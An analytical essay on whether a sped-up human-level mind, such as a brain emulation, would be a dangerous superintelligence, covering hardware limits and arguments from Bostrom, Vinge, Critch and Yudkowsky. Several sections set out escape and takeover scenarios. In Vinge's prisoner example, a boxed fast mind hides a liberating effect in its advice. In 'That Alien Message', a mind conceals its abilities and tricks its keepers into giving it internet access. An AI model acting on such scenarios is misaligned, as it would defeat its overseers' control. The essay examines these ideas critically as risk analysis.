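# Would a human-level mind run at high speed be a dangerous superintelligence?

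## What it would mean to run a mind faster

A speed superintelligence is a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. The usual example is a person's mind running on a computer. It has the same intelligence, habits and memory as before, but it does a year of thinking in one working day. Since at least the early 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether such a mind would outclass humanity or would just be a person with a lot of time.

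The disagreement mixes the question of whether a human-level mind at high speed would be superintelligent with the separate question of whether it would be dangerous. A very fast mind might count as superintelligent but hurt nobody because it had no access to anything, while a fast mind of ordinary ability might still out-plan everyone who tried to stop it, even if it didn't count as superintelligent.

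### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition leaves open whether thinking the same thoughts faster counts as being smarter, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. Speed superintelligence is the form described above. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three could in time produce the others.

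Older writing uses "weak" and "strong" for the same contrast. In *The Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for fast thinking alone and "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed. He doubted that running a dog's mind fast for a thousand years would produce any human insight. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* (1998), Bostrom used "weak" and "strong superintelligence" in the same senses, but warned that the line between them may not be clear-cut. The newer terms are better because "weak" suggests something feeble, and a mind a million times faster than its keepers may not be feeble.

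The standard example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing the internal processes that cause them. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. Emulation isolates the effect of speed, because a faithful copy has the same abilities as the person copied and differs only in pace.

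Subjective time is time as the thinking mind counts it. The speed-up factor is the number of subjective seconds that pass for each second of outside time.

### Where the large numbers come from

Claims that a mind could run thousands or millions of times faster than a human's start by comparing neurons with computer hardware. A neuron firing rapidly spikes one or two hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times. The ratio is about ten million, which is Bostrom's 2014 figure for how much faster a digital mind's components could be. Signal speeds give a different ratio. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second and light travels at 300 million, a ratio of 2.5 million; Bostrom put it at about two million. *Scales*, a chapter by the economist Robin Hanson on emulated minds, gives speeds of 0.5 to 120 metres a second for nerve fibres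 and about half the speed of light for signals on circuit boards, which puts the ratio between 1.25 million and 300 million.

The numbers are sound as far as they go, but none of them is a speed-up factor for a mind.

It isn't even obvious which neural rate to divide by. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings from human cortex often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second at rest and reach 10 to 20 or more during tasks. Using two spikes a second raises the ratio to a billion, but that doesn't mean a mind could run a billion times faster. A chip also does very little in one clock tick. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reports that the A100, a widely used AI chip, takes about 30 ticks to reach the nearest store of data and 200 to 350 to reach the next one out.

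The bigger problem is that a brain's neurons all work at once, while a chip has to simulate them in turns. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated the whole nervous system of a male fruit fly, 166,700 model neurons, on one programmable chip running at 80 million cycles a second. Comparing that speed with neurons firing 200 times a second suggests the chip should run 400,000 times as fast as the fly. It ran only about 15 per cent faster, taking 87 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of fly time.

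Ye's model advances in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, so to run in real time the chip must finish each step within 8,000 cycles. It handles 42 neurons at a time, so it needs nearly 4,000 rounds to visit every neuron once, and then it still has to deliver the signals. When Ye fed the model's eyes an unbroken white image, the extra activity made the chip run slower than real time.

More hardware speeds up a brain simulation, but unevenly. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated a fly brain of 140,000 neurons on twelve Intel chips designed for brain-like signalling. By Ye's comparison, that system runs between about 18 times faster and about six times slower than real time, depending on how busy the network is. How much a real machine speeds up a mind may well vary with what the mind is thinking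 about.

### What a speed-up does to time

Suppose the engineering works and the factor holds steady. The rest is division.

| Speed-up factor | Outside time for one subjective year | How long a 0.1-second network delay feels | Subjective time in one outside day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 3.65 days | 10 seconds | 100 days |
| 1,000× | 8.8 hours | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.7 years |
| 10,000× | 53 minutes | 17 minutes | 27 years |
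| 1,000,000× | 32 seconds | 28 hours | 2,700 years |

In Bostrom's best-known passage on the subject, which Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000× reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right. Four hours at 10,000× is about four and a half years, enough for a thesis that needs only reading, thinking and writing. Bostrom also says the fast mind would see a friend's dropped teacup fall over several hours, which is a little too long, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, or 75 minutes at 10,000×.

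The column on network delay is as important as the one on years. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would wait more than a subjective day for a reply from a distant server. If it depended on many such replies, it would spend most of its subjective time waiting. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a task helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

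### What speed costs

Hanson argues in *Scales* that the cost of running an emulation should rise nearly in proportion to its speed over a wide range, because the brain's work divides among many parts. Below that range, memory becomes the main expense. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow mind needs as much memory as a fast one, so halving an emulation's speed roughly halves its cost only while computation is the main expense.

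The computation that runs one mind at 1,000× speed could instead run about a thousand minds at ordinary speed. The single fast mind needs only one brain's worth of memory instead of a thousand. It also has greater serial depth, which is the number of steps that can happen one after another in a given time, each depending on the one before.

Nobody knows how much computation a brain needs at ordinary speed. In 1998 Bostrom estimated 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat a range of 10^15 to 10^30, depending on how much biological detail matters. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18. If 10^15 is enough, El Capitan has the raw arithmetic capacity to run one mind at about 1,700 times ordinary speed, and running it at a million times ordinary speed would take nearly 600 such machines. If the brain needs 10^17, the million-fold speed would take about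 57,000 machines. If it needs 10^30, El Capitan could run a mind at only about two trillionths of ordinary speed.

Even these calculations overstate what the hardware can do, because memory and the links between chips are tighter limits than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues find that these are the bottlenecks in simulations of mammal-sized brains. Peak processing power has been growing about threefold every two years, while the speed of memory has been growing 1.6-fold and that of the links 1.4-fold.

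Power also rises with speed, and practically all of it ends up as heat. A living brain draws about 20 watts. An emulation that was equally efficient at ordinary speed, far beyond any present machine, would still draw 20 megawatts at a million-fold speed-up. The machine would also have to be small. A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, so a signal in the fastest fibres crosses it in 1.4 thousandths of a second. At a million-fold the crossing has to take 1.4 billionths of a second, in which time a signal on a circuit board travels about 20 centimetres. The machine therefore can't be much bigger than a head, yet it has to shed as much heat as a small power station's output. If the hardware were spread over a hall 100 metres across, the same calculation would limit the speed-up to about 2,000×. These estimates are rough, because much of the brain's traffic is local or runs in slower fibres,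 and a clever layout would loosen the limit. Still, a thousand-fold speed-up looks like a problem of money and engineering, while a million-fold one is close to the physical limit.

A fast mind also needs input at its own pace. In a simulated room that runs equally fast, it would hear and see normally. Through an ordinary microphone, a mind running at 1,000× would hear a person talking normally say one word every seven minutes of its own time. Some critics conclude that speeding up a brain can't work, because a programmer can set a simulation's clock to any rate, but the input from outside then arrives in the wrong form, and a brain without usable input breaks down. The objection has some force, since sensory deprivation does affect living brains, which Zanichelli and colleagues report is a point often made by people who think an emulation needs a body. But it applies only to a fast brain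 wired to the ordinary microphone, not to one in the simulated room.

The simulated room also takes computing power. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, while human behavior expresses only about 10. At a million times human speed, the mind would put out 10 million bits a second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. Its senses would take in 10^15 bits a second, so its surroundings would have to run right beside it, on the same sort of hardware. A mind content with text could manage on far less input. It could read anything already written without waiting for anyone, and it could exchange letters with people who live at a slower pace.

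### How near the premise is

Nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed. The closest attempt in scale was a model of 86 billion neurons that researchers at Fudan University ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it was 65 to 119 times slower than real time. A model of the human cerebellum, on an older Japanese supercomputer, was 578 times slower. Running the Fudan model at 1,000 times real time would require at least a 65,000-fold speedup, even without adding the detail it lacks. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Fudan team had to guess the wiring from a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, and that they gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have.

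Schons considers a lack of data the main obstacle, and a much bigger one than computing speed. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single connections is about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells by the time of the 2025 report.

Research on flies is much further along. Researchers published the complete wiring of a female fly's brain in 2024 and of an adult male's nervous system in September 2026. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a model that joins such a map to a virtual body with 96 leg muscles. When the model is prompted to turn, the activity in its steering neurons is much like a living fly's. But according to the same article, complete maps exist for only a few species and show how a nervous system is organised, not how it operates.

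The male fly map also prompted a series of online demonstrations, including one in which a virtual fly plays a video game. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace never ran the full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly, trained a separate network to translate between the two, and got highly realistic fly walking. Lifelike behaviour is thus poor evidence that the brain inside is a faithful copy, which is a reason to doubt that talking to a human emulation could certify it.

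Schons expects the first human emulation in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain differ more. Schons thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, while the McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years.

The fast artificial minds that exist are language models, which are not emulations of anyone. Commercial models typically produce between a few dozen and a few hundred words a second, while a person speaks two or three, so they talk perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than people. It is unclear what speed-up factor this implies, because a model may write thousands of words of working before it answers a question that a person settles at a glance, or immediately answer one that would take a person a week.

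## The view that speed alone is enough

People accept that an organisation can do intellectual work that none of its members could do alone. Nobody designs an airliner alone, and a major reason is that a working life is too short. An engineer running at 10,000 times ordinary speed would have 10,000 years of thought for every calendar year, enough to learn aerodynamics, then metallurgy, then avionics, and to do each department's design work in turn. If the organisation counts as more than human, the engineer seems to as well.

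*Superintelligence 5* turns this into a general rule that a single mind should do at least as well as a comparably fast group at anything the group can do. A group gains from its numbers only on tasks that split into parts, it loses time to communication, and it can't finish any one part faster than a member can. A person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. The exception is that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches. A fast mind could try those approaches one after another, but this is less plausible for a copy of one particular person than for minds in general, because that person may still have the same blind spots after ten thousand years.

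Bostrom's emulation, which writes a thesis in an afternoon, is the clearest example of the view because it differs from the person copied only in speed. The example assumes that the thesis needs no experiments and that its author can work alone for years. It doesn't show any danger, however. In the passage that Milan quotes, the fast mind orders a replacement for a teacup, reads a couple of papers and takes a nap while the teacup is still falling. For the fast mind to be a threat, the argument must also include someone for it to outwit.

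### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge had described such a contest in 1993, in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in at home with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over some years of their own time, the readers would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

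The masters keep the prisoner for advice, which is useful only if they act on it, and each time they act, they change something outside the prison. The prisoner has far more time to look for advice with a hidden second effect than the masters have to find that effect. If a master takes an eight-hour day to check a proposal, the prisoner has about 900 years to prepare the next one. This is a good argument that speed alone is enough, because the prisoner never needs a thought that an ordinary person couldn't have.

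Vinge's timing doesn't quite work, though. At a million-fold speedup, ten subjective years last about five minutes outside, so the masters could read a page or two but build nothing. If they took a week to act, the prisoner would wait 19,000 years. Vinge thought that such a mind "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time", and three weeks is about 57,000 subjective years. The escape therefore has to happen within weeks, through masters who act fast on what they read. The argument is stronger at lower speeds. At 1,000×, the prisoner would wait only 19 years for the masters to act, and burning out after 57,000 subjective years would take 57 years outside.

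It also assumes that the masters let the prisoner say enough to hide something in the advice. If they accept only a yes or a no, extra centuries of thought don't let the prisoner tell them any more. But they would also get much less use out of the prisoner, and masters with a competitor might not accept that for long.

### People in slow motion

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, also argued from this gap in speed, but his scenario had no prison. He noted that transistors are ten million times faster than brain cells, and suggested that digital minds might eventually run that much faster than people. To such a mind, one second would last 116 days, and people would seem about as active as plants. Critch asked his listeners to imagine these minds working all over the world for a calendar year, which would be ten million years to them, and then to picture things turning out fine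 for people.

Critch put the argument to about 30 people and showed about half of them a slow-motion film of people beside an arriving train. He reported that everyone became more thoughtful at the comparison with plants, and that those who saw the film spent considerably more time thinking of ways things could go wrong. Critch judged the reactions himself, and they show that the film is persuasive but not that it is right. The film was meant to illustrate the ten-million figure, which compares components rather than minds. One viewer worked out from the frame rates that the film slows people by about 26 times, where Critch had said 100. Language models can already write faster than people speak by either factor, so the film may be a better guide than the ten-million figure.

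A more concrete version of the threat requires only modest speeds. Suppose a mind runs at 1,000 times human speed and exchanges text messages with a thousand people. It could give each person a minute of undivided thought and still answer them all within a minute of outside time. It could hold many remote jobs, use the money to found a company, and hire staff for physical work.

A thousand live phone calls would be much harder. The mind would have to switch to a different caller every second of its own time, and no human could keep track of the conversations. Separate copies could each take a call, but then the advantage would come from the number of copies rather than from speed. The hired staff would also work at human speed, and any of them might become suspicious.

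### *That Alien Message*

The best-known story about fast thought is *That Alien Message* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 signals, which turn out to form a picture 512 cells by 256. A second picture arrives ten years later, and a third ten years after that. By then, physicists have a fair theory of the world in the pictures.

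Earth is a simulation, and the pictures are frames of a video that its makers are showing it. The makers aren't very bright. Humanity hides its abilities, persuades the makers to give it internet access, and tricks one of them into mixing the ingredients for molecular machines. This takes half a billion years on Earth and three days outside. The story puts humanity in the position of an AI in a box and the makers in our position.

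The story implies a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, which is 60,000 times Bostrom's higher figure. But speed is only one of humanity's advantages in the story. A planet of several billion people with those abilities has several million potential Einsteins, and they all get ten years with each frame, whereas a single fast mind would get only its own ten years. Later, a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth while nearly everyone else lies frozen. Even so, a hundred million people pass through that crew, serving about 45 years each. Nobody in the story has to stay sane, curious and committed to a plan for longer than a career. The makers are also less intelligent than the humans, with Einsteins who might match our undergraduates, and Yudkowsky attributes the victory in his closing line to being smarter as well as faster. If the story had only one person of average ability, and keepers of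 average ability, it would be equivalent to Vinge's prisoner example.

The lesson Yudkowsky himself draws is about evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The blogger titotal objected in 2023 that a few frames can't yield relativity, since they leave far too many theories open. The physics supports the objection. Over three frames at 30 a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres. The relativistic correction to Newton's theory is around one part in a billion at the Earth's surface, so over that distance it is less than the width of an atom. No webcam could detect it, and Newton's theory is much simpler to write down.

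Yudkowsky said only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He also points out that the theoretical limit on learning from data is high. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so a few million bits could in principle single out one theory among more than anyone could list. Some of his defenders add that the equations of relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images supply megabytes of data. Critics answer that the code must also account for the camera, the apple and the planet, which takes far more than a kilobyte.

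This gives little support to the view that speed alone is enough. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and needs infinite computing power. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit of length, so a mind that checked them a million times faster would reach programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time, and even a one-kilobyte program has about 8,000 bits. A mind that could infer relativity from a falling apple would have to be far better than people at guessing which theories to try, and running a person faster wouldn't give them that ability.

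People can still do a lot with little data when they have time. In June 2022 a member of the forum that hosts the story posted an unexplained binary file of about 17 kilobytes and gave readers two weeks to decode it. They took two days to find the short rule that had generated the whole file from three starting numbers, and one reader reproduced the file exactly. They had help that nobody would get from real aliens, because the file used a standard computer format for numbers and contained no noise.

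Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares give a better historical example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the 1919 eclipse, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. A good enough reasoner wouldn't have needed to wait for the eclipse. That seems right, although astronomers needed decades of observation to establish the oddity.

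### Why more people can't replace time

The best theoretical argument for speed is in a later technical report, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century is separated from the eleventh mostly by time, in the sense of serial depth, where each discovery depends on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and told them about it. A larger population in the eleventh century might have discovered electricity sooner, but it couldn't have worked on the transistor at the same time.

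Suppose a project needs *W* years of work, and its longest chain of steps that depend on one another takes *D* years. If *n* people divide the work perfectly, the project takes at least *W*/*n* or *D* years, whichever is larger. Hiring more people reduces only *W*/*n*, while speeding up the workers by a factor of *s* divides both *W*/*n* and *D* by *s*. With 100 years of work and a 20-year chain, a team of five or 500 needs at least 20 years, but one person at 1,000× speed needs about five weeks. This assumes that every step is thinking, since faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as a crop growing.

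As evidence that real research has such chains, Yudkowsky notes that the chipmaker Intel did not try to bring out new chips twice as fast by doubling its research staff. Research cost Intel about 17 per cent of sales, so doubling the staff would have been painful but possible. He infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on ones it hadn't made yet. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. In that case the chain would include work at other laboratories, and faster minds at Intel alone wouldn't shorten it much.

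Chess gives another example of the limits of adding people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people in a game played over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone. Few of the voters were masters, so the result is better evidence of how badly crowds combine their thinking than of what extra time would have done for any one of them.

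Brains perform few sequential steps for their size, because neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second. Anything a person does in a second, such as recognising a face, therefore takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many billions of neurons take part, which neuroscientists call the hundred-step rule. Yudkowsky estimates that a single processor of 2013 could run about 10^14 sequential events in a day. By comparison, a conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10^12 remarks. At a hundred steps a second, a brain performs about 2.5 × 10^11 sequential steps in 80 years, so the processor could run as many in a day as a brain does in about 400 lifetimes.

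The 400 lifetimes are counted in events as small as a single multiplication, so they don't amount to 400 lifetimes of thought. Ye's fly simulation, for example, needed thousands of clock cycles for each step of its model. A speed-up also wouldn't change how a person thinks from one moment to the next. A sped-up person would still recognise a face in about a hundred steps, but would finish sooner. They would gain depth by fitting more thoughts into each outside day, with each thought able to build on the last. That is valuable in research, where chains of thought run through whole careers.

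Yudkowsky also argues that thinking is usually the slow part of research. He points out that most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, while astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments. If equipment were the limit everywhere, nobody would leave it idle. This suggests that most laboratories are limited by their staff's time, but the staff spend some of that time preparing samples and running machines, which a fast mind in a computer wouldn't do for them.

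At 17, he used to ask what would happen once computers did the research that makes computers faster. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers are themselves computers, the second doubling takes nine months, the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. By 2013 he no longer thought faster hardware would be a key factor. The serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004, new chip factories take a long time to build, and he expected better algorithms to matter more. Elsewhere he denies that a sped-up human would be a superintelligence.

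### When speed starts to pay

Language models were able to write faster than any person for years before they contributed much to research. According to a threshold version of the argument, this is because speed helps a mind little until it can keep working without getting stuck and waiting for human help, and then helps a great deal.

Suppose a mind runs at 1,000× human speed and needs an hour of a person's help whenever it gets stuck. If it can do *L* hours of human-pace work between interruptions, its effective speed-up is *L* / (*L*/1,000 + 1).

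| Hours of work between requests for help | Effective speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1× |
| 8 | 8× |
| 40 | 38× |
| 1,000 | 500× |
| 10,000 | 909× |
| Never needs help | 1,000× |

The mind thinks at the same speed in every row. On these assumptions, the benefit of speed rises steeply with how long the mind can work unaided, but there isn't really a threshold. Up to a few hundred hours, a mind that can work ten times longer unaided gets nearly ten times more out of its speed. How sudden the rise looks from outside depends on how quickly independence improves. Going from 8 hours to 1,000 takes seven doublings. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also in the supplement, that the length of task AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, according to the evaluation group METR. If that continued, each doubling would take about as long as the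 one before, and the last few would bring most of the gain.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such thresholds to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron and grows if it leads to slightly more. Yudkowsky recounts that in the first reactor the number was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. They also cite chimpanzees, which have brains similar to ours but a third or a quarter of the size, and have not gone to the moon. The chimpanzee comparison supports the idea that small changes can have enormous effects, but it isn't evidence about speed, because what separates people from chimpanzees is the size and wiring of their brains.

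An emulation of a capable scientist would start with most of the ability it needs, since people can already do research. But one person may not be able to do research unaided for long. Scientists depend on colleagues to notice their mistakes, and an emulation would have to notice its own or wait for someone thinking at normal human speed to notice them.

Critics also say that returns diminish, so a thousand times the thinking yields much less than a thousand times the progress. Supporters of the threshold argument can accept this. At 1,000×, a century of thought takes about five weeks, so if research consists mostly of thinking, somebody would have the theories of 2100 in 2030. Another decade of work might add little to them, but that wouldn't matter much because they would already be far ahead of the other theories of 2030.

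### Speed in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Yudkowsky and Soares use speed mainly to show how far a mind could surpass human beings. They estimate that existing hardware could run human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. They start with the usual figure that transistors are about ten million times faster than neurons, then divide it by a thousand in case each neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row.

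*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement, explains that the calculation assumes a machine with separate circuitry for every neuron, hundreds of transistors each, all working at once. It isn't a forecast of what a detailed brain simulation would need. For a human brain's 86 billion neurons, 300 transistors apiece comes to about 26 trillion, not counting the wiring for the connections between them. The 10,000 figure is a reasonable estimate of what physics allows, but no such machine exists today.

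The *If Anyone Builds It* website accepts that Amdahl's law would keep output from rising as fast as thought. In its example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours of riding to the shop and back by horse, so a car ten times faster cuts the trip only to an hour and twelve minutes. The website argues that fast thinkers would work on the slow part, by getting more from old data, running many tests at once or designing quicker ones. But its fast thinkers are a civilisation of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and others like them, running at 10,000×, so the argument, like *That Alien Message*, combines speed with numbers and talent.

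They treat better thinking as a separate advantage from speed. Their main argument is about AIs that keep improving at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and it doesn't require a fast mind or a sudden takeoff. But they also say that strong superiority in only one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent. The conquistadors had steel, horses and local allies, and smallpox caused many of the deaths. Their victory shows that people can overwhelm others whose brains are no different from their own, but they didn't win by thinking faster.

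## The view that speed leaves a mind's limits in place

Speed helps a person solve problems they could have solved with more time, but not problems that need an idea they could never form. Some writers think that much of what there is to know depends on ideas no human could form. If so, a person running at a million times ordinary speed would quickly reach the limits of human thought and get no further, and a true superintelligence would need a mind that can form concepts people can't.

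### The fast dog

Arguments for this view usually start with Vinge's imagined dog, which lives a thousand years at high speed without gaining any human insight. In his introductory *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom on brain emulation, had given a reason on a mailing list in 1997. He argued that a speed-up lets a mind solve more problems in a given time but doesn't improve its ability to find good solutions. He wrote that an uploaded dog would remain a dog "even if it lives for millennia".

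Real dogs provide some evidence. The hundreds of millions alive today together live through roughly a thousand years every minute without getting any closer to learning algebra. But each of those dogs starts from scratch, while the dog in Vinge's thought experiment would keep its memories, so a single dog taught for years is a more useful comparison. The psychologist John Pilley taught a border collie called Chaser the names of more than a thousand toys in about three years. Chaser learned more names with more time, but there is no sign that she was getting closer to a theory of gravity.

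Brent Allsop, another member of the mailing list, objected in 1998 that the molecules on the early Earth were less intelligent than a dog, yet they had produced dogs and people. But evolution did that by changing designs over billions of years, while a sped-up dog keeps the design it has. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first. A sped-up person, unlike a dog, might learn how to do the rewiring, which is one way a speed superintelligence could eventually produce a quality superintelligence.

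### Could an average person discover relativity?

In the same 1997 discussion, the software developer Hal Finney similarly argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, though he admitted that cheating might be hard to prevent.

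The test would be informative if the person failed, but success would show only that patience is enough to solve puzzles that somebody else has already set and solved. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, and a friend had to introduce him to the geometry he needed. Much of his achievement was seeing which question to ask, which an intelligence test doesn't measure because it provides the questions.

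Finney's claim is plausible, but it is about the average person, and anyone building an emulation could scan a brilliant physicist instead. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, though hardly any of them could have invented it, so a fast mind of ordinary ability could still use what geniuses have published. There would be a ceiling on all fast human minds only if some discoveries were as far beyond Einstein as relativity is beyond the average person. Finney's example isn't evidence that such discoveries exist, though it makes them easy to imagine.

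### Did people cross a threshold that dogs never reached?

The dog argument assumes that a gap like the one between dogs and people could occur again above people. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), it couldn't, because a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. The novel's future has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences.

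There is a serious case that most of the difference between chimpanzees and people may come from two changes, and that there may be nothing comparable left to gain. The first change is that people can represent ideas that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, which is Yudkowsky's example. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch pointed out in 2002 that chimpanzees trained on written numerals take about as long to learn each new number as the one before. Children struggle with the first three or four, then grasp how the whole system works and can name numbers nobody has ever mentioned to them. The second change is that language lets people pass on what they learn, so that one person's discovery becomes available to everyone.

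Yudkowsky rejects this argument in his 2013 report. He agrees that language allows thinking to accumulate across centuries, but he doubts that people have got most of the possible benefit, because they can't copy a skill directly from one head to another, as machines might. He answers the objection that the first step, from no accumulation to a little, brings most of the gain by arguing that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did. This is weak evidence, since the press depended on speech and writing, and its effects are hard to separate from those of the science that developed alongside it.

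He finds it even harder to believe that people have reached the limit of generality. An obvious further step would be a mind that could edit its own program to represent each new problem in a suitable way. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past".

Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology people can now imagine seems to be within human understanding. But that would be true even if some technologies were beyond us, because people can hardly list technologies they can't conceive of. The dog analogy is also inconclusive, because it shows that time doesn't close every gap between minds but not that there is another such gap above us.

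### The person who can't learn linear algebra

Yudkowsky's best-known example against a single threshold concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices usually taught to first-year science students. Many people try to learn it and fail, and he thinks some of them probably never could. Suppose one of those who never could is immortal and never gets bored. By following simple rules on an endless paper tape, they could work through every step of a simulation of John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's most gifted mathematicians. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person running the simulation still wouldn't, because their own brain would contain nothing suited to working with its ideas. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could in principle run the same simulation.

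The argument is directed against the view that humans can understand anything because they can carry out any computation. Finney had already made much the same point in 1997, when Bostrom suggested half-seriously that trained dogs could carry out the steps of a superintelligent program. Finney replied that the dogs would have created a superintelligence without being one, and Bostrom agreed.

Simulating von Neumann's brain by hand would also be impractically slow. Bostrom's lowest estimate is that a brain performs 10^14 operations a second. A person doing one operation a second would need about three million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. Someone running at a million times ordinary speed would still need about three calendar years.

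The example shows that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. It's less clear whether many people could never learn linear algebra. Most of those who failed had only a term or two and were busy with other things, and nobody has spent fifty years on it with a good teacher. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities don't learn arithmetic despite a lifetime of patient teaching, so time can't make up for every difference between human brains. It might still make up for the difference between a poor mathematics student and a good one.

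Yudkowsky's remark that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences" comes from his discussion of computers that do research on faster computers, not from the linear algebra argument. He uses speed there as an illustration because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones, and he notes that humans didn't come to dominate the planet by having the fastest neurons. In 1997 he had told the mailing list that a sped-up person is a superintelligence if intelligence means computing power, but not if it means smartness.

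### Problems and mysteries

The examples so far have been dogs, average people and struggling students, but two other writers have argued that even the most capable person has limits of this kind.

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Reflections on Language* (1975), divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. His reason is biological. Children's brains come prepared for languages of a certain kind, which lets them learn one quickly from patchy evidence but would make a very different kind hard or impossible to learn. Chomsky expects the human ability to form scientific theories to be similar, with strengths and limits that come from the same source. He often compares people to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. More practice doesn't help, because a rat has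 no concept of a prime number.

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of it. He argued that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness. They know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through observation, and he thought no concept derived from either could connect the two, though the explanation might be simple for a different sort of mind. A speed-up wouldn't change a person's senses or powers of introspection, so if McGinn is right, a person could think about consciousness for a million subjective years and still be unable to explain it.

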